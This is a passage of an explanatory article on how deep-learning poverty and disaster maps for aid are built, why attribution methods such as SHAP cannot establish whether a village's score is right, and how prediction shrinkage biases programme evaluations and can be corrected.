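# Explainability and reliability of deep-learning predictions in humanitarian and development decisions

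## How deep-learning predictions for aid are made and why they are hard to interpret

Aid agencies, governments and researchers use machine-learning models to estimate things nobody has measured recently, such as how poor a village is, how many people in a district lack food, which buildings an earthquake destroyed, or how far a river will flood. Many of these models are deep networks, which compute their output through many layers of numerical transformations learned from examples. A model can be explainable without being reliable, and vice versa. Explainability is the degree to which a person can find out what drove an output, while reliability depends on how often the output is wrong and by how much.

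A programme officer has cash grants for villages below a poverty line. One village has had no household survey for six years, and a map computed from satellite images gives it a wealth score slightly above the line. If the officer relies on the score but the village is actually just below the line, its people miss out on the grants. *Beyond Point Predictions* (Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that even small prediction errors matter. Researchers have studied satellite poverty maps more closely than any other prediction of this kind, mostly in Africa.

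### From a household survey to a wealth map

The process starts with interviews, which for most African maps come from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), a programme of nationally representative household surveys in more than 90 low- and middle-income countries. Interviewers ask what a household owns and what its home is like. In *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being*, Yeh, Perez and colleagues (2020) used the number of rooms, electricity, the quality of the floor, water supply and toilet, and ownership of a phone, radio, television, car or motorbike. They scored descriptions such as floor type from 1 to 5, then took the first principal component of all the answers, the weighted sum that captures the most variation between households. An item that tends to rise and fall with the others gets a larger weight.

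The result is a wealth index. Yeh and colleagues scaled theirs to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Pettersson and colleagues used the International Wealth Index (IWI), which runs from 0 for a household with none of the listed assets to 100 for a household with all of them.

A wealth index is a proxy for poverty. Economists usually define poverty by consumption, which the DHS does not record. In six other surveys from three countries, for which Yeh and colleagues had data on both wealth and consumption, a village's wealth accounted for about half of the variation in the logarithm of its consumption. So even a perfect prediction of the index would put some villages on the wrong side of a poverty line based on consumption.

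Next, the researchers average the index over the households interviewed in each village or urban area, known in surveys as a cluster. Yeh and colleagues had about 26 households per village. The model learns to predict this average. Averaging removes the differences between rich and poor households in the same village before any satellite data is used.

The researchers then pair each average with images centred on the neighbourhood's published coordinates. Yeh and colleagues took their daytime images from the Landsat satellites. Each image covered a square 6.72 km on a side and combined three years of pictures to remove clouds.

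A deep network has millions of adjustable weights, but one national survey supplies only a few hundred labelled places, too few to train it well. Xie, Jean and colleagues (2015) proposed a way round this in *Transfer Learning from Deep Features for Remote Sensing and Poverty Mapping*, and Neal Jean and colleagues at Stanford made it the standard approach with a 2016 article in *Science*, *Combining satellite imagery and machine learning to predict poverty*. Researchers first train the network to predict night-time brightness from daytime images. Brightness is only loosely related to wealth, but satellites record it everywhere, so this step needs no survey. The network learns features, which are quantities computed from the image, that distinguish roads, buildings and farmland without anyone labelling them. Researchers then fit a model that predicts the survey's wealth figures from those features.

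A Tanzanian model shows the arithmetic. Sarmadi, Rögnvaldsson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Explaining Satellite Based Poverty Predictions with Convolutional Neural Networks*, began with a ready-made 53-layer network that had already learned to classify ordinary photographs. They retrained it to predict night-time light from images 2.24 km on a side. Their smallest training set held 325,785 images of Tanzania, and 99.4% of them were practically dark, so they discarded most of the dark ones. The last layer before the output produces 1,280 numbers for each image. For 608 surveyed neighbourhoods, they fitted wealth to these numbers with a plain weighted sum:

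$$\hat{y} = b + w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_{1280}\, z_{1280}$$

Here ŷ is the predicted wealth, each z is one learned feature, and each w is the weight on that feature. The fitting method, ridge regression, picks the weights that minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2$$

which is the squared error over the surveyed neighbourhoods plus a penalty on large weights. To score a village that no one has surveyed, one runs its image through the network, takes the 1,280 numbers and computes the sum.

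Most newer models no longer use night-time light as an intermediate step. Yeh and colleagues trained directly on wealth, using both day and night images as inputs, and got better predictions. Pettersson and colleagues train a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on roughly 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 countries. Its input for each place is a sequence of up to 26 Landsat images along with night-time lights. *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* (Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues, 2026) introduced Tempov, a model from Stanford and the World Bank that learned its features from three million pairs of unlabelled images. Each pair shows the same place in two seasons, and training pushes the network towards the same output for both, so that it ignores the season and keeps what is lasting. Like the Tanzanian model, all of these models still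 end with a linear step applied to a long list of learned numbers.

Both researchers and aid programmes use the finished maps. For example, *Temporal Dynamics of Development Aid in Africa* (2026) studies Chinese and World Bank projects using predicted IWI as the outcome. It cautions that this outcome contains prediction error because a model generated it.

### Why the computation resists reading

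Anyone with the Tanzanian model's file can print all 1,280 weights and, for the officer's village, all 1,280 feature values. Suppose feature 412 has a high value there and a large positive weight. This does not help the officer understand the prediction, because nobody has established what feature 412 measures. In a regression on road width and distance to market, people define each input before fitting the model. A learned feature is defined only by the computation that produces it, which runs through dozens of layers. People can try to infer its meaning from the images for which its value is high, but one person may notice that many contain roads while another sees the edges of settlements.

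For a long time, published attempts at such interpretation were limited. Sarmadi and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found studies that showed a few filters (the network's pattern detectors) responding to buildings or fields, but no analysis of how those responses related to predicted wealth. They add that the network might well have produced the same images before it had any training related to poverty.

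The sum itself is also hard to interpret. The Tanzanian model has more than twice as many weights as surveyed neighbourhoods, so infinitely many sets of weights would fit the data equally well. The ridge penalty selects one set by favouring small weights, which spreads any signal over all the features that carry it. If two features are exact copies of each other and together need a weight of *c*, putting all of it on one copy gives a penalty of *c*². Splitting it evenly gives (*c*/2)² + (*c*/2)², or half as much, so the method splits it. If building density shows up in a hundred nearly identical features, each gets about a hundredth of the weight. An analyst who deletes one of them will see the prediction barely change and may wrongly conclude that building density does not matter.

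Even a complete reading of the features would reveal correlates of poverty rather than poverty itself, because training rewards any pattern that went along with wealth in the surveyed villages, whatever the reason. Night-time light can mislead, for example, because gas flares at oil fields in southern Nigeria shine brightly over places that are not rich. The flares appear not to have distorted the predictions of Yeh and colleagues' combined model, because it also used daytime images, but a second input won't always correct a misleading one. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poverty Mapping*, treat this as the field's basic difficulty, since the proxies are imperfect and each captures its own scale of space and time. Some hardship leaves no trace in an image. A village whose migrant workers have just lost their jobs in the city looks the same from orbit a month later.

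Yeh and colleagues concede that their network is harder to interpret than a simple measure of night-time brightness, and suggest that this may put off policymakers. Sarmadi and colleagues suspect the same. Neither group tested this, and officials might hesitate for other reasons, such as doubts about accuracy.

### How it works, why it gave this score, whether the score is right

A person who asks for an explanation of the village's score may want to know how the model works in general, including what data went into it, what its features compute, and how it combines them. They can learn this from an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow the whole computation, but not from a deep network, for the reasons just given.

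Or the person may want to know why this village got this score. Explanation methods try to explain, after the fact, what drove a single prediction. The explanation is often an attribution, which gives each part of the image a share of the output. Software can draw these shares as a heat map over the village.

The officer with the cash grants mainly needs to know whether the score is right, and neither kind of answer establishes that. A heat map might correctly show that the score depends on a group of shiny new roofs, but a charity may have paid for those roofs after a storm, and the village may still be poor. Conversely, a survey team can confirm the score without knowing anything about the network, for example by measuring an IWI of 30 where the map gave 31. Checking the score requires ground truth, meaning measurements taken on site. The officer has none for this village, so the best available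 substitute is the model's record in comparable villages that surveyors did visit.

Researchers usually sum up that record as R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where ȳ is the average of the true values. Perfect predictions give 1, and guessing the average everywhere gives 0. Some papers report r² instead, the squared correlation between predicted and true values. It is more lenient, because a model that rates every village ten points too rich can still reach an r² of 1. As Pettersson and colleagues point out, R² measures accuracy relative to guessing the average. A continent that contains both Cairo and remote Sahelian villages has a great deal of variation to account for, so a model can earn a high R² by telling cities from countryside and still miss individual villages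 by a wide margin. A prediction interval speaks more directly to the officer's problem. It is a range meant to contain the true value with a stated frequency, say 90%, and its coverage is the share of cases in which it really does.

A programme with a cut-off can make exclusion errors, which leave out eligible people or places, and inclusion errors, which give aid to ineligible ones. If the poverty line is 20 IWI, a village at 18 with a predicted score of 23 is wrongly excluded, and a village at 24 with a predicted score of 17 is wrongly included. These errors do not simply balance out, because predictions tend to shrink toward the mean. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud, 2025) describes how this makes the poorest places appear richer than they are and the richest appear poorer. Because the map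 predicts averages, a destitute family in a comfortable village can also go without aid even when the prediction for the village is exactly right.

### Other predictions, and simpler models

Other predictions that relief organisations use raise similar questions. A network can mark buildings damaged by an earthquake or a bombardment by comparing images taken before and after. Flood models use rainfall and terrain to forecast which places will flood. Hunger forecasts draw on rainfall, food prices and reports of conflict. Responders may have to act on a damage map within days, before anyone has inspected a building, whereas people using a poverty map usually have time for a survey if someone will pay for it.

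Some of these systems are not deep networks. Models that use mobile-phone records, social-media activity or counts of objects in an image typically add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on features that people defined in advance. Zheng and colleagues call such features easier to interpret, and they are, because the meaning of a feature like "number of trucks" is clear. But which features appear most important can still depend on which ones the researchers included. Among the studies that Sarmadi and colleagues compared, one found that trucks mattered most for predicted wealth, while another, which used a different list of features, ranked distance to the nearest urban area and night-time light highest.

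### Why ground truth is scarce

A DHS survey costs about US$1.5 to 2 million for one country, according to Tan and colleagues. In most African countries, at least four years pass between national surveys of consumption or assets. Yeh and colleagues calculate that at this rate an African household would be surveyed less than once every thousand years on average. Each DHS round also draws a fresh sample of neighbourhoods, so there is rarely a second measurement of the same village to show whether it has become poorer. The figure for each village is based on about two dozen households, so the ground truth is itself an estimate with its own error.

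Tan and colleagues note that surveys are often sparsest where deprivation is most severe or hardest to observe. Interviewers cannot go door to door in a war zone, and fighting can impoverish or empty a district long before the next survey. A model may therefore be less accurate in places surveyors could not reach than its results in surveyed places suggest.

To protect the people it interviews, the DHS randomly shifts the coordinates it publishes, moving each urban location by up to 2 km and each rural one by up to 10 km. The images used by Yeh and colleagues extend 4.75 km from the centre to the corners, so a village moved further than that does not appear in its own image. One Tanzanian location was moved into the sea, so the data of Sarmadi and colleagues pair an image of open water with the wealth of a village. Sarmadi and colleagues tried moving locations back to where the villages probably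 were, but accuracy fell, so it is unclear whether their estimates were any closer to the true locations than the published coordinates.

### The surveys and the famine-warning network since the US aid cuts

Most of this ground truth came from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), a programme run by the contractor ICF, with the United States Agency for International Development (USAID) as its main funder from 1984. Early in 2025 the US government cancelled the programme's 2024–2029 contract, worth about US$237 million. *Written evidence* to the UK Parliament (Abdel Ghany, 2026) dates the cancellation to January, while The DHS Program says USAID's support ended in February. The cancellation affected about 60 planned surveys, including some already in progress for 25 countries. The archive stayed online, but for months new researchers could not register for access and nobody added new data.

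The programme survives in reduced form. In July 2025 the Gates Foundation gave ICF an emergency grant of US$39 million, which lasts until June 2028, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added US$4 million. Abdel Ghany reports that the money keeps the archive open and pays to finish interrupted surveys in fewer than 15 priority countries, but that training, technical support and research on methods have stopped. At a meeting in May 2026 the programme's staff counted six new datasets in six months and 15 surveys under way, with some countries still looking for funds, according to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026). Pettersson and colleagues were therefore too pessimistic in their 2025 paper on debiasing, where they thought new DHS data unlikely. Nobody has secured funding for the period after the Gates grant. A United Nations task force plans to report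 on long-term solutions in March 2027.

Losing surveys would harm poverty mapping in two ways, because surveys supply both the examples that models learn from and the data used to check their predictions. Technical progress can make up for part of the loss of training examples. Zheng and colleagues report competitive accuracy in Malawi with 144 labelled places, a tenth of the usual survey sample. Such progress does not replace the data needed for checking. A model trained on surveys from the early 2020s will still produce maps in 2030, but without new measurements no one will be able to tell how far those maps have diverged from actual conditions.

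Hunger forecasting was also interrupted in 2025. Analysts at the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government set up in 1985, combine crop reports, market prices, satellite data and local knowledge to project hunger about eight months ahead. Aid groups use these projections to position food before a crisis, and researchers have trained prediction models on the network's past classifications. On 27 January 2025, when the network covered nearly 30 countries, USAID ordered the contractor that managed it to stop work, and the website went offline two days later, according to Eco-Business' *Global hunger monitor faces ‘large gap’ after US aid cuts*. Reporting resumed in early May, according to FEWS NET's *Global Food Security Update* (2025), and the website returned in June, with monthly country reports to follow from July. The pause also left gaps in the data, which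 FEWS NET (2025) promised to fill.

Coverage has been uneven since then. In the summer of 2026, FEWS NET updates stopped for Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen, where hunger was widespread and the United States had cut aid. After aid organisations protested, the State Department said reporting on all three would resume in September, according to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026). At that point, FEWS NET had published nothing on Gaza since the autumn of 2025.

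## What mathematics shows about explanations of a prediction

The officer deciding on cash grants could ask for an attribution of the village's score, which assigns some of the points to the buildings and some to the lights at night. Attribution methods are formulas, so mathematicians can prove what a user may conclude from them. Most of the difficulties appear with just two inputs. Let x₁ be building density and x₂ night-time light, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the model's score be f = x₁·x₂. The village has a value of 1 for both inputs, so its score is 1.

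### Ways to divide up a score

The gradient for an input is the rate at which the score changes when that input changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. In this village, it is 1 for both density and light. In a densely built place with no light, the gradient for density is 0, because extra buildings leave the product at zero. With an image, software computes a gradient for every pixel.

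Occlusion replaces part of the input and records the change in the score. With an image, one greys out a patch and runs the network again. In the example, setting either density or light to 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0. Each input therefore seems to account for the whole score, and the shares add up to 2 even though the score is only 1.

Shapley values avoid this double counting. Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation among the players of a game, and the machine-learning version, SHAP, dates from 2017. For a model with *d* inputs, the share of input *j* is

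$$\Phi_j = \sum_{J} \frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(J \cup \{j\}) - v(J)\bigr)$$

where the sum runs over every set *J* of inputs that leaves out *j*. The term v(J) is the model's score when it receives the village's true values for the inputs in *J* and some stand-in for the rest. The bracket is therefore what the true value of *j* adds. The fraction in front is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in *J* come before *j*. A Shapley value is thus an input's contribution averaged over every order in which one could reveal the inputs. An image cut into 100 patches has 2¹⁰⁰ sets of patches, more than 10³⁰, so software estimates the average from a sample.

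Integrated Gradients needs a baseline input x′, such as a black image. It moves from the baseline to the real input in a straight line and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(x' + t\,(x - x')\bigr)\,dt$$

### One village, several explanations

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the product x₁·x₂, where x₁ is density and x₂ is light, to show how much an explanation depends on the baseline. With a baseline of (0,0), an empty and dark place, revealing density first leaves the score at 0. Revealing light then raises it to 1, so light gets the credit. In the opposite order, density gets the credit. Averaging the two orders gives each input 0.5.

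If the baseline is instead (1,0), a place as built-up as the village but dark, revealing the village's density does not change the prediction, because the baseline already has that density. Density therefore gets 0 and light gets 1. Integrated Gradients gives the same answers as Shapley values for both baselines. Neither explanation contains an error, and they differ only because one compares the village with empty land and the other compares it with an unlit town.

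*OperatorSHAP* (2026) therefore advises researchers to report the baseline with the attribution. Choosing a baseline is harder than reporting it. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point. Satellite images have the same problem, since a black square could be mistaken for deep water or missing data.

Much software fills in the missing inputs with values from other places in the data instead of a single baseline, which requires choosing which places to draw from. Suppose half the villages have 0 on both inputs, half have 1 on both, and the model is now f = x₁, so it ignores light. The average score is 0.5, and a village at (1,1) scores 0.5 above it. The interventional version of SHAP draws the missing density at random from all villages, whatever their light, and gives density 0.5 and light 0. The conditional version draws only from villages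 with the same light, all of which are densely built, and gives each input 0.25, so light gets half the credit even though the model never uses it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that only the interventional version guarantees a zero for an input that cannot change the prediction. However, this version runs the model on combinations that no real village has, such as dense and dark, where training did nothing to make the output sensible.

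In practice, explanation methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that using a feature's contribution to a score to infer how the score would change with that feature can be no better than random guessing. For example, learning that building density added ten points to a village's score does not establish that a few more buildings would raise it further.

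The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the score being explained and either the baseline's score or the average score of the comparison places. It is linear if its attributions for a sum of models equal the sums of its attributions for each model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. These properties are also part of the usual argument for Shapley values, which are the only attributions that have both, treat interchangeable inputs equally, and give unused inputs zero.

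The first condition is that the class of possible models is moderately rich, a requirement neural networks easily meet. The second is that the user's question concerns the model's behaviour near the village, while the comparison places extend beyond that area.

A model with density as its only input is enough to show why the theorem holds. Under completeness, density gets the whole difference between the village's score and the average over the comparison places. Suppose models A and B both give the village 30 points and both average 20, so density gets +10 in each. Slightly denser villages score higher than 30 in model A and lower than 30 in model B. Model B's scores for cities and empty countryside keep its average at 20.

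Suppose an analyst sees +10 and answers, with probability *p*, that more buildings would raise the score. The analyst is right about model A with probability *p* and right about model B with probability 1 − *p*. These probabilities add up to 1, just as they would if the analyst answered by tossing a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same thing can happen with many inputs, and that more sophisticated ways of reading the attributions don't help.

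This is a worst-case result. A particular poverty network may behave like model A, and most users would probably guess that it does, but the attribution can't confirm their guess because it is the same either way. Plain gradients fall outside the theorem because they are not complete. A nonzero gradient gives the right direction for a small enough change, but how small depends on the model.

The theorem does not rule out testing the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that once users have stated exactly what they want to know, running the model repeatedly on altered inputs can do better than many elaborate attribution methods. For example, a user can increase the density of buildings in the input to see whether the score rises, or add and remove a watermark to see whether an image classifier depends on it.

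### Replies and later theory

Critics had objected to Shapley values before the theorem. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argued that the game-theoretic formula does not suit the purposes people use it for. Later research has mostly examined what else a user needs to know for an attribution to be useful.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) defines an explanation as informative if, among the models the user considers possible, it rules out some predictions for other cases that the score alone would have allowed. If the model could be any differentiable function, a gradient is uninformative, even when the user knows a limit on how steep the function can be. One can always bend the function in a tiny area around the village to produce any gradient within that limit without changing its predictions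 for other villages. The gradient becomes informative if the user also knows a limit on how fast the slope can change. Likewise, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but becomes informative if their depth is limited. Collecting explanations for many villages does not help if the models can be arbitrarily complex.

These proofs concern tabular data, so they do not directly cover networks that take in images. They also use a strict standard, counting only what a user can rule out with certainty, while an officer might reasonably act on what is probable. Still, an officer who has not been told about a network's smoothness cannot use it.

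In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers propose a remedy, which is for providers to attach a card to each explanation stating the range of cases it holds for. One of their examples is a model of heart disease. Among similar patients, SHAP values for age appear to rise with age, yet raising one patient's age and leaving everything else unchanged lowers that patient's predicted risk. This happens because the SHAP values of the other inputs also change with age. It cannot happen in an additive model, which is a sum of functions of one input each, but x₁·x₂ is not additive and deep networks generally are not either. The card therefore shows how much the prediction changes when age is varied for a group of similar patients, and a wide spread in these changes means the doctor should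 not trust the pattern. The provider produces the card by running the model on altered inputs, much as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

Researchers often rank inputs by their average importance over a whole dataset, but these rankings can be unreliable when inputs are correlated, as density and light usually are. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that with correlated inputs no such ranking can at once match the trained model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. If retraining can produce one good model that relies more on density and another that relies more on light, any fixed ranking of the two is wrong for one of the models. The researchers found that rankings changed in 68% of 77 public datasets when they retrained the model with a different random seed. Averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models brought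 reversals below 1% but left interchangeable inputs tied. For a poverty map, a tie between density and light would often be accurate.

Defenders of attribution accept much of this. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, an essay in the newsletter Mindful Modeler, objects to "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should use these methods until someone has defined exactly what they measure. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) redefines SHAP to avoid all the known cases of unsatisfactory results, though there may be others nobody has found yet. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, suggest treating explanations as statistics of a complicated function, which seems the most useful approach. Very different sets of incomes can have the same average, but people still find averages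 useful because they know what an average leaves out. Few users of a heat map know what it leaves out.

### Faithful explanations of wrong predictions

Suppose that all these problems were solved and the officer had an explanation that described the model perfectly. Researchers call such an explanation faithful, though they disagree about the details. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), an explanation can mean either that the prediction depends on certain inputs or that those inputs are enough to support it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which deals with language models' explanations of their own answers, proposes testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. In each case, one checks the explanation against the model, which doesn't require checking conditions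 in a village.

In a hypothetical country, density and light are equal in every surveyed village and both match wealth. One model uses only density and another uses only light. They give identical scores in every surveyed village, so no accuracy test on those villages can distinguish them. The invented figures below show what happens in villages outside the survey.

| Place | Density | Light | Density model | Light model | True wealth |
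|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed village | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Village beside a gas flare | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Crowded settlement without power | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the crowded settlement, a faithful attribution for the density model gives all the credit to density. It correctly describes how the model produced its score, but the score is wrong by 0.8. Beside the gas flare, the same attribution is also correct, and the score is right. The officer can learn from the attribution which model is in use, and someone who knows about the flares can then guess where it will fail, but that knowledge has to come from outside the model.

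Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even perfect accuracy and a perfectly faithful explanation would not show that a model reaches its predictions in the way the world produces the outcomes. Measuring accuracy means comparing predictions with outcomes, and measuring faithfulness means comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison tests what causes the outcomes. If a map's scores depend heavily on paved roads, a ministry cannot infer that paving roads will make villages richer, but it could test that hypothesis by following villages before and after they get a road.

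### Finding a fault, and ruling one out

The case for using attributions is stronger when the user already knows that some input should not matter. Suppose some satellite images have a black strip along one edge where the sensor recorded nothing. The strip has no bearing on how people live, so if an attribution highlights it, an analyst can fill it with ordinary farmland and run the network again. If the score changes, the model depends on the strip, and the analyst has found a fault without any ground truth. Günther and colleagues likewise regard attributions as useful heuristics for debugging and exploring data, where an occasional false lead does little harm.

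Proving that a model does not use an input is much harder. In the model x₁·x₂, changing the density of a completely dark place never changes the score, although density matters everywhere else. Checking more places is not always enough. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a function of two inputs, with data lying on a ring, for which the first input's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring even though the function clearly depends on that input. This happens because interventional SHAP also runs the function on combinations of inputs off the ring, and the function's values there are chosen so that the contributions to the first input's SHAP value cancel.

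They solve this by shuffling each column of the data table separately before computing the SHAP values, so that the rows include combinations that never occurred together. They prove that if an input's average SHAP value, ignoring signs, is close to zero on the shuffled table, leaving it out will have little effect on the predictions. The guarantee also holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular program for estimating these values. However, the test errs toward keeping inputs, so a team may keep one that matters only for combinations that do not exist, such as a brightly lit village with no buildings.

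## What mathematics shows about the size of prediction errors

Mathematics can help estimate how far a village's score lies from its true wealth, which even a perfect explanation of the score would not show. Part of the error is systematic, and an analyst can calculate its size from R². The rest varies from village to village, but an analyst can estimate its typical size from a modest number of surveyed villages.

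### Why the poorest places look richer than they are

Suppose many villages have nearly identical satellite images, and a third of them have an IWI of 10, a third 20 and a third 30. A network trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting 20 for all of them. It therefore overestimates the poorest villages by ten points and underestimates the richest by ten.

The amount of shrinkage follows from R². Let y be a village's true wealth, ŷ its prediction and e = y − ŷ the error. If ŷ is the best average guess given the image, the errors average zero among villages with the same prediction, so e is uncorrelated with ŷ. The variance of true wealth then splits into two parts, Var(y) = Var(ŷ) + Var(e), and R² is the share that belongs to the predictions. Now fit a straight line that gives the average prediction at each level of true wealth. Its slope is

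$$k = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{y}, y)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{y})}{\mathrm{Var}(y)} = R^2$$

The middle step holds because y = ŷ + e and e is uncorrelated with ŷ.

If R² is 0.75 and the mean score is 30, villages with a true score of 10 get an average prediction of 30 + 0.75 × (10 − 30) = 15, and villages with a true score of 70 get an average prediction of 60. Real networks come close to this rule. In their 2025 paper on debiasing, Pettersson and colleagues trained models on African survey data that reached an R² between 0.74 and 0.76, and the average slope of predictions against true scores was 0.79.

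Villages with a prediction of 15 have an average true score of 15, because the errors average zero at each value of the prediction. Shrinkage is therefore no reason for the officer to mark down every low prediction. It matters when someone starts from the true scores, for example by asking what predictions villages with a true score of 10 receive.

Collecting more training data won't remove this compression of predictions. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (Ting, 2024) studies the same problem in astronomy. It shows that in linear regression, noise in the inputs compresses predictions however large the training sample and however accurate its labels. Reducing the compression would require inputs that carry more information about wealth.

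### How shrinkage hides part of a programme's effect

Researchers often evaluate a programme by comparing the average predicted wealth of villages that took part with that of villages that did not. If the programme adds 8 points, the true averages might be 38 for participating villages and 30 for the others. With a slope of 0.75, the predictions average 36 and 30, so the estimated effect is 6 points.

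Pettersson and colleagues prove this by writing each prediction as ŷ = ky + m + u, where m is a constant and u is noise that averages zero. The constant cancels in the difference between the groups and the noise averages out, which leaves k times the true effect. *Using Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning to Estimate the Livelihood Impact* (2021), a study of electrification, derives the same result for comparisons of villages before and after a programme.

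The proof assumes that the participating villages were chosen at random, that the shrinkage is linear, and that the noise is unrelated to the programme. The last assumption can easily fail. A programme that hands out metal roofs may change the image more than it changes wealth, while one that hands out phones may not show up in the image.

For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a farmer burned a field, the result holds without assuming a linear relationship. In *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes*, Rambachan, Singh and Viviano (2024) prove that comparing predictions between treated and untreated groups gives the true effect multiplied by a factor below 1. They assume that the treatment was random, that the outcome leaves the same traces in satellite data everywhere, and that the treatment changes the data only by changing the outcome. They surveyed papers in leading economics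 journals that used remotely measured outcomes, and half made this comparison. In an Indian trial that paid farmers not to burn their fields, they estimate that it understates the effect by 47%.

If the factor differs between groups, the estimate can even have the wrong sign. Suppose half the villages gain 8 points and have a factor of 0.3, while the other half lose 4 points and have a factor of 0.9. The true average effect is a gain of 2 points, but the predictions show an average loss of 0.6 points.

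These proofs treat the image as a consequence of wealth. If a programme instead raises wealth only through things the image shows, such as irrigation canals, the predicted difference does not shrink, because the best average guess given the image is already right on average for both groups. The same is true of any two groups whose differences in wealth are fully visible. This may explain one result in the 2025 paper, in which Pettersson and colleagues compared African districts with and without Chinese-funded education projects. Surveyed wealth differed by 13.02 points and predicted wealth by 13.01. Dividing the predicted difference by the slope of 0.79 would have overestimated the gap at 16.5 points. The projects were not assigned at random, so the 13 points do not measure what they achieved.

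In every case, the bias depends on whether the prediction error changes with the treatment. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026) tested this in a simulation modelled on 35 Russian ports. When prediction errors were unrelated to the treatment, the largest bias was below 0.2%, although the estimates varied 2.8 times as much as they would have with measured outcomes. When the errors shifted at the eastern ports alone, the bias was about 10%. Shrinkage also makes the error change with the treatment, since a programme that raises a village's outcome by 8 points changes its prediction error by 2.

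### Ways to undo the shrinkage

Linear calibration correction uses a calibration set, meaning surveyed villages that the network did not train on. The analyst fits the line ŷ = ky + m to them and then solves it for wealth:

$$\hat{y}^{\,L} = \frac{\hat{y} - m}{k}$$

In the running example, k is 0.75 and m is 7.5, so a prediction of 15 becomes 10 and an effect of 6 becomes 8. This adjustment does not require a survey of the villages in the programme.

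Dividing by k also magnifies the noise. In the example, the mean squared error rises from 25% of the variance of true wealth to 33%, which lowers R² from 0.75 to 0.67. The electrification study instead added a penalty during training for the largest average error in any fifth of the wealth distribution. When Pettersson and colleagues trained models with this penalty, the slope rose to 0.99 and R² fell to between 0.67 and 0.70, about what the arithmetic predicts. Corrected scores are therefore better for comparing group averages but worse for estimating the wealth of a single village. Linear calibration also keeps the villages in the same order, so a programme for the poorest thousand would select the same villages as before.

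Tweedie's correction, named after the statistician Maurice Tweedie, adds a term that depends on how common each prediction is:

$$\tilde{y} = \frac{\hat{y} + \sigma^2\,\frac{d}{d\hat{y}}\log p(\hat{y})}{k}$$

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, which must follow a normal distribution, and p is the density of predictions in the village's group (inside or outside the programme). The calibration set supplies k and σ², and the predictions supply p. Pettersson and colleagues prove that the corrected scores give the right average effect, but linear calibration gives the same estimate because the added term averages zero within each group. It averages zero because the average of the derivative of log p is the integral of p′, which is zero.

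The experiments used a different version of the correction, which set k to 1 and, for the survey data, took the slope of the density from the training data instead of from each group. The proof does not cover this version, so the evidence for it is how well it performed. In a simulation where predictions had an R² of about 0.5, the slope of estimated effects against true effects was 0.535 without correction, 1.008 with linear calibration and 0.995 with Tweedie's correction. For the African aid projects, Tweedie's correction reduced the average error in the estimated differences from 0.69 to 0.57 points.

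*Prediction decomposition for causal analysis* (2026) raises a more basic objection to all corrections of this kind. The slope k comes from comparing rich villages with poor ones, but a programme's estimated effect depends on how much the prediction changes when one village becomes richer. Suppose the slope between villages is 0.75, but a village's prediction rises by only 0.3 points for each point its actual wealth rises. A true effect of 8 points then appears as 2.4, and dividing by 0.75 gives only 3.2. The objection seems right, and researchers can't measure the difference between the two slopes from a single round of surveys.

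Prediction-powered inference avoids the problem by measuring the error where the programme operates. To estimate the average wealth θ of a region, it takes the average prediction for N unsurveyed villages and subtracts the average error in n surveyed ones:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{y}_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_j - y_j)$$

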